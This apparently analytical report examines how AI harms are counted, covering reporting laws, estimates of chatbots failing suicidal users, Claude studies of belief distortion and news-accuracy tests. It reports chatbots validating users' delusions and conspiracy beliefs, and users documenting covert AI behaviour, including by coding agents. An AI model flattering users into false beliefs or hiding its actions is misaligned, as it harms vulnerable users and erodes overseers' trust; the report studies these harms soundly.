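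A teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot would probably be reportable in Europe if the model were large enough, because the system may have contributed to a death, but it probably would not be in California. The strictest American reporting rules therefore don't cover the user-level failures that are best documented in the news and the courts.

Most conflicts among parties don't qualify for reporting either. The tools behind deepfake scams are not usually high-risk systems under the EU Act, and the loss to each victim is too small to meet California's threshold. Discrimination is the most likely exception, because the Act's high-risk category includes software that organisations use to decide whom to hire or to assess people's credit. If a lender's model unlawfully penalised certain groups, the breach of fundamental rights could trigger a report even if no applicant had noticed.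 European regulators may therefore receive reports of slow, hidden conflicts that journalists almost never find, but the public would not see those reports.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the definition of a "serious incident" is too narrow and excludes many harms that are serious by a common-sense standard. But with lower thresholds, regulators would have to read many more reports, and companies might send in trivial ones to protect themselves. CalMatters describes a more limited demand from people who want stronger regulation, which is that California lower its threshold enough to cover the agent break-ins. Most of the break-ins caused no death or injury and so may not have met the current threshold.

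In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how the law could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The recommendations he released on 18 November would expand incident reporting, require companies to prepare verified plans for shutting down their models, and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency. Random Lengths News mentions no proposal to make companies report wrong answers or dependence on chatbots. If the state adopts the changes, its records will include more incidents in which systems malfunctioned and harmed outsiders, but user-level failures will appear in them almost as rarely as before.

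A law can require companies to report less dramatic events if the trigger is something they can observe, as the American crash reports for self-driving vehicles show. A chatbot's mistake has no comparable trigger, because the company usually sees only the conversation, and any harm happens after it ends.

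## Failures measured inside products and reported by users

A company can't see what happens after a conversation ends, but it can count the conversations before any victim talks to a journalist or lawyer. OpenAI published some of these counts in October 2025, and outside researchers have used them to estimate how often chatbots fail people who are thinking about suicide.

### From a share of users to millions of conversations

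OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week out of roughly 800 million users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

Mengesha and colleagues used this figure to estimate how often any chatbot, not only ChatGPT, encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. For each week, the calculation is:

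failing conversations = US chatbot users × 0.0015 × share of undesired replies

They took ChatGPT's worldwide user totals, assumed that 18 per cent of those users are American, and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the result up to include rival chatbots. They based the share of undesired replies on OpenAI's tests of successive models. They assumed 60 per cent until July 2025; 20 per cent in August and September, after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model; and 8 per cent from October, after OpenAI updated GPT-5. The table shows the calculation for the first and last months.

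| Step | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| Those in the United States (18%) | 25 million | 153 million |
| US weekly users of all chatbots | 34 million | 243 million |
| Those with signs of suicidal planning (0.15%) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Share of undesired replies | 60% | 8% |
| Failing conversations a week | 31,000 | 29,000 |

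The method gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, of which about 2.4 million failed, and about 12 million in 2025, of which about 4 million failed. Although the annual number of failures rose, the weekly number fell during 2025. If the number of users grew steadily that year, failing conversations peaked at about 150,000 a week in July, and about four-fifths of the year's total came before August.

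### Hard tests and ordinary use

The share of undesired replies is the weakest part of the calculation. OpenAI picked its test conversations because they were likely to draw a bad answer, and it warned that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The 60 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use. If the real share in 2024 was 6 per cent, the total for that year would fall from 2.4 million to 240,000.

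OpenAI seems to have an estimate for ordinary use. It reports that the October update cut the rate of undesired replies about self-harm by an estimated 65 per cent compared with the August version of GPT-5, but it doesn't give the rate. Mengesha and colleagues assumed a similar reduction, from 20 to 8 per cent, so the improvement in late 2025 has better support than the number of failures before or after it.

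The drop from 60 to 8 per cent is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's results. Clinicians who graded answers to difficult conversations about suicide found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. A 52 per cent reduction would bring 60 per cent down to 29 per cent, not 8. Using 29 per cent for the last three months would raise the 2025 estimate to about 5 million.

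"Undesired" is also a broader category than the one Mengesha and colleagues wanted to count, because it covers any reply that does not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines. A sympathetic answer that does not mention a helpline might count alongside one that encourages suicide. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

The 0.15 per cent figure has a different problem, because detectors of rare events produce many false alarms. If the true share were 0.05 per cent, a detector that caught all of these users but wrongly flagged one in every thousand others would report 0.15 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges some false positives and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, but it does not publish the detector's error rates. Mengesha and colleagues also applied this single worldwide figure from October 2025 to American users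 in every month since January 2024, when far fewer people used chatbots, possibly for different purposes.

### Extending one company's rates to every chatbot

By December 2025, more than a third of the estimated American users were on products other than ChatGPT. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, many of them teenagers. Its characters tend to agree with users and validate their thinking. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT's rates may hide differences among users and products, and they suggest separate estimates for teenagers and character platforms.

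Anthropic has published test results for its Claude models, but not the share of users who talk about suicide. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Anthropic judged a model's response appropriate.

| Test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A longer conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation that an earlier model had begun | 36% | 73% | 91% |

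The older model failed in about 3, 44 or 64 per cent of cases, depending on the test. The failure rate therefore depends at least as much on the test as on the model, and nobody outside the companies knows which test is closest to everyday use. Anthropic ran these tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives on its own website, so customers may get better answers than Claude gave in the tests.

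The result of an outside test was favourable but less precise. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Claude in March 2026 with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. When testers signalled a crisis or self-harm, Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But even if the true totals were a hundred times smaller, chatbots would have failed in tens of thousands of these conversations each year, far more than any tracker records.

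### Failing conversations and injuries

For the same kind of failure, Mengesha and colleagues found only 2 incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in their AIID search. AIM had 8 for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and trend stories left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

Dividing 4 million by 12 gives about 330,000 failing conversations for every AIID record in 2025, but this ratio doesn't measure how many injuries the database missed. Most failing conversations probably led to no injury, and the AIID usually leaves out bad replies that had no consequences, although three of the 12 records describe safety tests that only produced such replies. One injury may also follow hundreds of failing conversations, since some of the teenagers in the lawsuits over chatbot deaths had talked to the chatbot for months.

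Estimating how many injuries the trackers missed requires knowing how often a failing conversation contributes to one, which nobody has measured. If one in a million did, chatbots would have contributed to about 4 injuries in the United States in 2025, and the press could have found them all. If one in ten thousand did, there would have been about 400, and the AIID's six individual cases for that year would be 1.5 per cent of them. People who discuss suicide with a chatbot were often already at risk, so a researcher would also have to estimate what would have happened without the conversation.

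### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. A small language model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe.

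About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort users' beliefs. In some of these, Claude repeatedly agreed with users who believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. In others, it agreed that the user was a prophet or a god.

The team also searched for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720 in the sample) and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent (about 270). By comparison, the AIID added 20 incidents involving chatbots and companions from February to July 2026. Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

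In their checks, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". If the model often confused these two levels, the severe rate could be far off despite the high agreement.

In OpenAI's data, about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, including users to whom ChatGPT replied well. The 0.076 per cent for Claude is the share of conversations in which Claude might have made matters worse. The two figures measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence and doesn't support either of them.

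The rates also depend on what people use a product for. In the Claude study, moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1 per cent of those on software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of Claude's use. A chatbot that people use mostly for companionship could therefore have a much higher overall rate even if it behaved exactly like Claude.

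### Failures that users like

Companies also learn about problems when users press "thumbs down" or complain. Sharma and colleagues found that this feedback misses many of the failures they studied. Among conversations sent to Anthropic as feedback, users rated those with moderate or severe potential for distortion more positively than average. This may be because people who want to hear that they are right like answers that agree with them, even when those answers harm them.

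This result weakens a more reassuring one from an earlier Anthropic study of emotional conversations. Anthropic found that people generally sounded more positive as a conversation went on, and inferred that Claude wasn't reinforcing negative patterns. But mood is a poor measure of whether a conversation helped, since a user might also sound more positive after Claude tells them a conspiracy theory is true.

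The feedback data also suggest that conversations with this potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The kind of people who send feedback and their trust in AI may both have changed.

### What product data leave out

The Claude study could not have measured conflicts among parties, because it first removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. This exclusion was reasonable, since the study examined whether Claude weakened its users' control over their own lives, and an assistant should not strengthen a scammer's control. Some possible conflicts remained in the data. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages at users' request and supplied tactics for psychological manipulation. The recipients did not take part in the conversations, so the study has no evidence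 of what happened to them.

The companies' reports on misuse give examples of scams and hacking, but not the share of conversations that contain them. Since the companies' disclosures on distress do give rates, readers can't compare the two to tell whether distress or crime is more common.

Companies also decide who sees the data. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let outside partners, including the evaluation organisation METR, run their own analyses of how people use Claude. Anthropic paid for the analyses, limited them to consumer accounts and manually reviewed every result before passing it on. The review protected users' privacy but also let the company see unfavourable results first.

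Companies also do not have to keep publishing such figures. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new figures for suicidal planning, psychosis or emotional dependence. Without a second figure measured in the same way, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the 0.15 per cent has risen or fallen.

### Tests of answers about the news

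Outsiders can test a chatbot without the company's data by asking it questions and checking the answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested news answers in 14 languages this way. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, professional journalists evaluated more than 3,000 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. The table compares the main results with those of two tests from 2026.

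| | EBU and BBC, October 2025 | Forum AI, May 2026 | Full Fact, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, free versions | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek |
| Questions | News questions in 14 languages, from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries | More than 3,100 questions about news topics | The same 22 questions every day for ten weeks |
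| Who judged the answers | Journalists | Forum AI's own AI model | Fact-checkers |
| Main result | 45% had at least one significant issue, and 20% had major accuracy problems | Nearly 36% of answers about elections had a factual error | Answers were usually right, with some confident errors |

Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that the EBU's percentages come from 2,709 responses, and that 81 per cent of them had an issue of some kind. According to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*, Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

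The EBU test followed a smaller BBC study published in February 2025. The EBU reported that, for the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the two rounds. The 45 per cent figure comes from a wider group of broadcasters, so it does not show a deterioration from the BBC's 37 per cent. The EBU planned to look for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). In July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

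Some of the errors in the EBU test harm broadcasters as well as users. Sourcing problems, which affected 31 per cent of answers, include missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. If an assistant attributes a false claim to a broadcaster, it misleads the user and damages the broadcaster's reputation. The broadcasters have a stake in the result, because AI companies compete with them for audiences and the EBU cites the test when it argues for rules that favour public media. The journalists' judgements may still be sound, but a neutral group might have given sourcing less weight.

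Forum AI, a start-up led by the former Meta executive Campbell Brown, reported that chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 per cent of the time, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. That figure covers much more than factual errors, and a fallible AI model graded the answers. Grok had the highest rate of factual errors, which appeared in nearly 52 per cent of its answers about elections.

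The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked AI chatbots practical questions, such as whether voters need identification. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, describes mistakes that a single day's test could have missed. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. It had subtracted July's arrivals from a running total that also included 1 August. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots also gave an outdated weekly payment for asylum seekers, £8.86 instead of £9.95.

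An asylum seeker who relied on the old rate could plan badly, but would probably blame the government or their own memory. Few people check the answers. In the Reuters Institute's annual survey, 10 per cent of respondents said they use chatbots for news each week, but only 4 per cent of respondents said they always or often click through to the original source, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Forum AI also found that the answers that looked most professional, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors.

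Multiplying a test's error rate by the number of chatbot users would give an enormous count of wrong answers, but it would not show how many people were harmed, because the testers chose the questions and nobody relied on the answers. The tests do show that wrong answers are common enough that the AIID's few chatbot records are almost useless for estimating how often such errors occur.

### Posts that users share

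Shaffer Shane and colleagues studied cases of covert AI behaviour that users had posted on X, formerly Twitter. They kept only posts with a screenshot or a link to a shared conversation, scored each report out of nine for how clearly it showed such behaviour, and merged duplicates. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they collected 183,420 transcripts and identified 698 incidents.

The AIID created 217 IDs for incidents of every kind between November 2025 and April 2026. A search of one website for one type of failure found 698, more than three times as many. Most of the 698 would probably not qualify for the AIID because the search did not require a documented consequence, but some did cause harm.

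Incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing the subject rose 1.7-fold, so growing interest alone can't easily explain the rise in incidents. That rise could reflect wider use of coding agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot that only writes text.

People who post on X are a selected group. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose the site partly because many of its users work with AI or are interested in AI safety. Those users can recognise an unusual failure and have a reason to publicise it. Few people would publish a conversation about suicide or a medical symptom. The method also misses any system that successfully hides its behaviour, since the user has nothing to screenshot. A link to a conversation on the company's own website is much stronger evidence than a screenshot, which is easy to fake.

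### Complaints and surveys

Chatbot users seldom file official complaints, which could otherwise record private failures that trackers miss. In October 2025, WIRED reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had received about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT between January 2023 and August 2025. Most concerned ordinary matters such as subscriptions, but at least seven people alleged that the chatbot had caused or worsened delusions, paranoia or similar crises. By comparison, the FBI received 4,400 complaints of investment fraud mentioning AI in 2025 alone.

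The difference between these numbers partly reflects how easy it is to complain. A fraud victim knows a crime took place, has lost a specific amount of money and may hope to recover it, and the FBI runs a website for such reports. Someone who followed bad advice has no obvious agency to tell. Complaints to regulators therefore lean towards conflicts among parties, while OpenAI's published rates lean towards harm to users.

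Surveys can reach people who never complain, but those that Mengesha and colleagues cite ask mainly about use. In an October 2025 survey, 35 per cent of American adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. In another, from spring 2025, 52 per cent of American teenagers said they regularly used AI companions, and 12 per cent used them for emotional support. These figures show how many people could be harmed. To measure harm, a survey would have to ask whether the advice had made anything worse, and many respondents could not know.

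### Fraud and deepfakes on the same scale

Scams and fake sexual images are also far more common than the trackers suggest. The FBI received 4,400 complaints about AI-related investment fraud in 2025. If only 4.8 per cent of fraud victims complain, as in research for the Federal Trade Commission, those complaints would represent about 92,000 victims. The AIID had 21 matching incidents for that year.

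The real number could be much higher, because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. About 62,000 of the investment fraud complaints the FBI received in 2025 concerned cryptocurrency schemes in which a scammer first wins the victim's trust, often over weeks. The FBI associates these schemes with AI-generated media. Mengesha and colleagues scale up the complaints to estimate about 1.24 million victims in 2025, compared with about 850,000 in 2024, but they warn that nobody knows how many of the cases involved a deepfake.

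Both estimates may also be too high because the 4.8 per cent comes from surveys of mass-market consumer fraud in general, and people who lose their savings are probably more likely to report the fraud than people who lose 50 dollars. If a quarter of the victims in the cryptocurrency schemes complained, the total for 2025 would be about 250,000.

Security companies report steeper increases. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1,300 per cent increase in deepfake fraud attempts against call centres between 2024 and 2025, and a fourfold increase in deepfakes detected worldwide between 2023 and 2024. Neither figure comes with a starting number, and a company can detect more deepfakes because it has better tools or more customers. The figures also count attempts, most of which may fail.

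Researchers have surveyed people directly about sexual deepfakes. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2 per cent reported being victims and 1.8 per cent admitted to doing it to someone else. For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the child-protection organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States, and about one in 17 said they had been a victim.

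If Thorn's figure held for all of the roughly 34 million Americans of those ages, about 2 million would have been victims at some point. That is the same order of magnitude as the estimate of failing conversations about self-harm, though that estimate counts bad replies rather than people whom somebody had already harmed. The AIID added 23 incidents of synthetic sexual images and abuse between February and July 2026, and one of its records may cover a whole school.

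In these surveys, a few careless or joking answers can noticeably change the result when an experience is rare, and victims may deny the experience out of shame. Respondents also can't report fake images they have never seen, so even honest answers would produce an undercount.

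## How far the counts can be corrected for uneven reporting

Trackers miss most failures of both kinds. If they missed the same share of each, the omissions would not distort the division between user-level failures and conflicts among parties. Any correction therefore depends on how the capture rates for the two kinds compare. A capture rate is the probability that a given tracker records a failure of a given kind.

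### The ratio of capture rates

Let *C* be the true number of conflicts in some period and *U* the true number of user-level failures, and let *p* and *q* be their capture rates. A tracker then holds about *Cp* conflicts and *Uq* user-level failures, so an analyst observes:

observed ratio = (*C* ÷ *U*) × (*p* ÷ *q*)

In the dataset that Allmendinger and colleagues pooled from three trackers, misuse (domain 4) accounts for 43 per cent of incidents and system safety (domain 7) for 13 per cent, a ratio of 3.3. If conflicts were 3.3 times as likely as user-level failures to be recorded, the two would in fact be equally common. If conflicts were ten times as likely to be recorded, there would be about three user-level failures for every conflict.

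A failure must pass six filters to enter the tracker, so small differences at each one can easily compound into a 3.3-fold advantage. If a conflict were only 22 per cent more likely than a harm to a user to pass each filter, it would be 3.3 times as likely to be recorded.

The other five domains hold the remaining 44 per cent of incidents. The table shows how the result changes depending on where they go.

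| Treatment of the other 44 per cent | Conflicts to user-level failures | Observed ratio | Capture rates that would hide equal true numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 43 to 13 | 3.3 | Conflicts 3.3 times as likely to enter |
| All counted as conflicts | 87 to 13 | 6.7 | Conflicts 6.7 times as likely to enter |
| Split equally | 65 to 35 | 1.9 | Conflicts 1.9 times as likely to enter |
| All counted as user-level | 43 to 57 | 0.75 | User-level failures 1.3 times as likely to enter |

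Neither extreme is accurate, since the five domains include both false information given to users and economic harm to people outside the system. But the range between them is wide enough that a modest difference in capture rates, in either direction, could determine which kind is actually more common.

Published figures allow a rough check on which kind of harm is recorded at a higher rate, using one example of each. For 2025, the AIID has 21 matching investment scams, or one for every 4,400 of the roughly 92,000 American victims implied by the 4.8 per cent complaint rate. At the same capture rate, its six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts after conversations with a chatbot would represent about 26,000 cases.

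If chatbots contributed to fewer than 26,000 such cases, the AIID recorded them more completely than fraud, and a correction would increase the share of conflicts. To reach 26,000, about one in 150 of the estimated 4 million failing conversations would have had to contribute to a separate case. If a quarter of fraud victims complain, the threshold falls to about 5,000 cases. Nobody knows the true number, so this check can't show which way a correction would move the share, but it casts doubt on the assumption that a correction must always add user-level failures. That assumption is much safer for less severe harms, such as money lost through a chatbot's bad advice, because hardly any of these reach a tracker.

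### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many cases two incomplete lists have both missed. A biologist who wants to count the fish in a lake catches some, marks them and puts them back. If a tenth of the next catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. Epidemiologists apply the same reasoning to lists of patients, and an analyst could apply it to two incident trackers:

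estimated total = (entries on list one × entries on list two) ÷ entries on both lists

The estimate is sound only if being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. Trackers that share news sources break this condition. In the invented example below, 1,000 failures of each kind occur, but the press reports 600 of the conflicts and 120 of the user-level failures. Tracker A records half of what the press reports, and tracker B independently records a third.

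| | Conflicts | User-level failures |
|---|---|---|
| True number | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reported by the press | 600 | 120 |
| In tracker A | 300 | 60 |
| In tracker B | 200 | 40 |
| In both | 100 | 20 |
| Estimated total | 600 | 120 |

The method estimates only the number of failures that the press reported, because unreported failures could not enter either list. Both estimates are too low, and conflicts still appear five times as common as user-level failures, although the true numbers are equal. If the trackers had drawn on unrelated sources, the method could have come close to 1,000 for each kind.

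The AIID and AIM resemble the trackers in this example. Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. Their paper cites a 1993 epidemiology article on capture-recapture but doesn't apply the method to incidents.

Figures for the overlap are also scarce. Allmendinger and colleagues pooled the trackers and merged AIM records that duplicated an incident in the two edited databases, but their totals don't show how many they merged. They have released the dataset, so somebody could probably count the merged records.

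Such a count would have its own bias. The language model that matched the records was told to keep doubtful pairs separate, because a missed match only leaves a duplicate while a wrong match removes an incident. This rule suits a dataset of incidents, but it makes the overlap too small and the estimated total too high. Shared news sources lower the estimate, and nobody has measured the size of either error.

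With small numbers, the estimated total depends heavily on a few matches between the databases. For 2025, the searches for chatbots and self-harm left six individual cases in the AIID and three in AIM. The formula gives a total of six if all three AIM cases were also among the AIID's six, nine if two were, and eighteen if only one was.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose choosing one harm and estimating how much that harm and the exposure to it grew between two periods, rather than correcting a total. Exposure is the opportunity for the harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held.

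The analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and the period. For self-driving vehicles, the question is how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year. The analyst looks for an authoritative source, such as crash filings. If there is none, they combine partial sources, and if those are too weak, they ask experts for a plausible range. They abandon the estimate if the experts can't agree or if the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom.

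Dividing harm by exposure gives harm per exposure. The trends in exposure and in harm per exposure determine the classification.

| Classification | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Close monitoring, in case current safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for the people still exposed |
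| Receding | Falling | Falling | Possibly nothing new |
| Unclassifiable | Either trend is flat or too uncertain | | Better data |

These labels don't describe the size of a harm. In the self-harm case, failing conversations rose about 1.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, while relevant conversations rose about 3-fold. Harm per exposure therefore fell by almost half, so the case is labeled mitigating even though the estimated number of failures grew by more than a million.

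This result rests on less evidence than the two estimates suggest. User numbers and the 0.15 per cent figure cancel out, so harm per exposure is just the assumed share of undesired replies, averaged over the year. Its fall depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of successive models. One of the doubts about those tests would raise the undesired share in late 2025 from 8 per cent to 29, but harm per exposure would still have fallen, from 0.6 to about 0.4.

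The framework also estimates how likely each classification is. For self-harm, the researchers assumed that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. They drew many random values within these margins and adjusted the results for uncertainty about the direction of each trend. This gave a probability of 58.6 per cent for mitigating, 31.6 per cent for unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent for escalating. If the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, the same formulas give only about 17 per cent for mitigating and about 73 per cent for unclassifiable. That assumption is harsh because it treats the errors in the two years as unrelated, whereas an error that affected both years equally would not change the trend.

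The framework could classify two of the five harms the paper examines, chatbots' replies about self-harm and self-driving crashes. It classified both as mitigating, the crashes with a weight of 91 per cent. It could not classify deepfake investment scams, AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. The researchers explain that their method assumes exposure builds up through recorded use, whereas attackers declare nothing and most failed attacks go unreported. The method can therefore show whether some products are becoming safer to use, but at present it can show little about fraud and hacking, which make up much of the conflict category.

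### Whether stable biases cancel

Mengesha and colleagues rely on stable biases cancelling out between two periods. The formula for capture rates makes the condition precise:

recorded growth = true growth × growth in the capture rate

If the capture rate stays the same, recorded growth equals true growth, however low the rate is. Similarly, a change in the observed ratio of the two kinds of failure reflects a change in the true ratio only if *p* ÷ *q* has stayed the same.

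The AIID's records for 2024 and 2025 allow a small test of whether capture rates are stable. Matching investment scams in the records grew about as fast as complaints to the FBI about investment fraud, so the capture rate for this kind of conflict seems to have been roughly stable. Recorded individual cases involving chatbots and self-harm tripled from two to six, while the estimated number of failing conversations rose by a factor of only 1.7. If injuries grew in step with failing conversations, the capture rate for these cases rose by a factor of about 1.8.

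These numbers are very small, and two fewer cases in 2025 would remove most of the apparent rise. A rise is still plausible, because the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths were widely covered. If the capture rate for conflicts stayed constant while the rate for user-level failures rose 1.8-fold, the observed ratio of conflicts to user-level failures would fall by more than 40 per cent without any change in the true numbers. Comparing two years does not remove this bias, and an analyst might mistake the fall for a real shift towards user-level failures.

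The way incidents are measured may also change between periods, as it did when the OECD replaced AIM's classifier and when the AIID's editors searched the Balkan press for older cases. An annual comparison can hide a reversal within the year. The researchers acknowledge that their classifier treats a spike followed by a fall as a steady change, and failing conversations about self-harm probably rose sharply and then fell in 2025.

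### Ranking by entries or by people

Even a perfect correction for missing entries would not show how many instances of harm each entry represents. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate the lowest and highest number of instances behind each AIID record. By default the model saw only the record's title, description and named parties, not the news articles. The table compares three of their searches.

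| Harm | Entries | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, 2025 | 12 | 10,014 | 110,025 |
| Deepfake investment scams, 2025 | 21 | 23 | 970,166 |
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, 2024 | 6 | 15 | 71 |

There are almost twice as many entries for scams, which are conflicts among parties, as for chatbot failures, which harm users. By the lowest estimates, chatbot failures are more than 400 times as common as scams, but by the highest estimates, scams are about nine times as common as chatbot failures. The same records can therefore support either ranking, depending on the estimates used.

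The highest estimates include the few records that cover a whole platform or campaign, and may also include records that only partly matched the search. The units also differ, since an instance is a conversation in the first row and a person who lost money in the second. A bad reply may do no damage, so adding the conversations to the fraud victims would exaggerate harm to users.

More careful editing would narrow the ranges only a little. When a scam campaign reaches hundreds of thousands of people, reporters rarely learn how many paid. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* treats such uncertainty as unavoidable.

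### Weighting by severity

Another option is to give more weight to the worst incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository scores each AIID incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for several types of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and violations of human rights. The scale builds on the CSET taxonomy.

Malicious use appears to keep its lead when only severe incidents are counted, judging from the available summaries. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the number of incidents with moderate or high scores in several harm categories has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Malicious actors accounted for a growing share of these incidents over the last five years its summary covers. But requiring harm in several categories probably raises the share of conflicts. A sexual deepfake can violate its victim's privacy, rights and reputation at once,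 while a driver-assistance failure that kills one person may score highly only for physical harm.

An interactive chart from MIT shows the risk subdomains among incidents with severe or catastrophic harm, but the accompanying text does not include each subdomain's share. TIME also described the language model's ratings as not yet fully validated.

Adding the scores into a single total would raise a larger problem. The AI Incident Database does not claim, in its description of the scoring tool, that a given level means the same amount of harm in every category, so a 4 for financial loss may not be as bad as a 4 for physical harm. The categories also differ in how often incidents score above negligible. The MIT AI Risk Repository found only one incident that did so for direct environmental damage.

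The choice of weights can decide the result even when everyone accepts the scores. Suppose a tracker holds 100 conflicts, of which 95 score 3 and 5 score 5, and 40 user-level failures, of which 25 score 3 and 15 score 5. Conflicts lead by 100 to 40 in number of entries and by 310 to 150 when the scores are added up. But if each level counts as ten times worse than the one below, so that an incident scoring 5 weighs as much as 100 scoring 3, user-level failures lead by 1,525 to 595.

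Counting deaths would avoid some of this. The codebook of Allmendinger and colleagues has a separate code for fatal physical harm, so an analyst could use their dataset to count fatal incidents by risk domain, but would still have to read the fatal cases in domain 7 to separate passengers from pedestrians.

### Incidents per unit of use

In their insurance study, Trout and colleagues combined several imperfect data series, hoping that the biases would not all be in the same direction. They built one index of incidents and one of use for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, covering 2023 to 2025. They scaled each series to start at 1 in its first year, then averaged the series in each index.

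The usage index combines the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which has double weight. By 2025 the usage index had risen to 19.26 times its 2023 level and the incident index to 3.77 times, so incidents per unit of use fell to 19.6 per cent of their 2023 level. The researchers conclude that frontier AI is, on the whole, becoming more reliable per unit of use.

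The table lists the four series in the incident index with the weaknesses that the study notes. The last column applies this reference's definitions.

| Series | What it counts | Weakness noted in the study | Main kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incidents involving generative or frontier AI | A minimum, because it depends on media coverage or voluntary submission | Conflict |
| Lawsuits | 173 suits filed from 2023 to 2025 | Centred on the United States, and counts suits that no court has decided | Conflict, mostly copyright |
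| OpenAI | Notices and content removals under the EU's Digital Services Act, and reports of child abuse material | No 2023 data under the Act, and one bulk removal in 2024 so large that the researchers left it out | Conflict, mostly misuse |
| Anthropic | Banned accounts and reports of child abuse material | No 2023 data on bans, and a projection for part of 2024 | Conflict, mostly misuse |

The four series have different biases, but none mainly measures how AI fails its users. If a chatbot gave millions of people slightly worse advice, none of the series would change much. The index therefore provides little evidence that frontier AI has become more reliable for its users.

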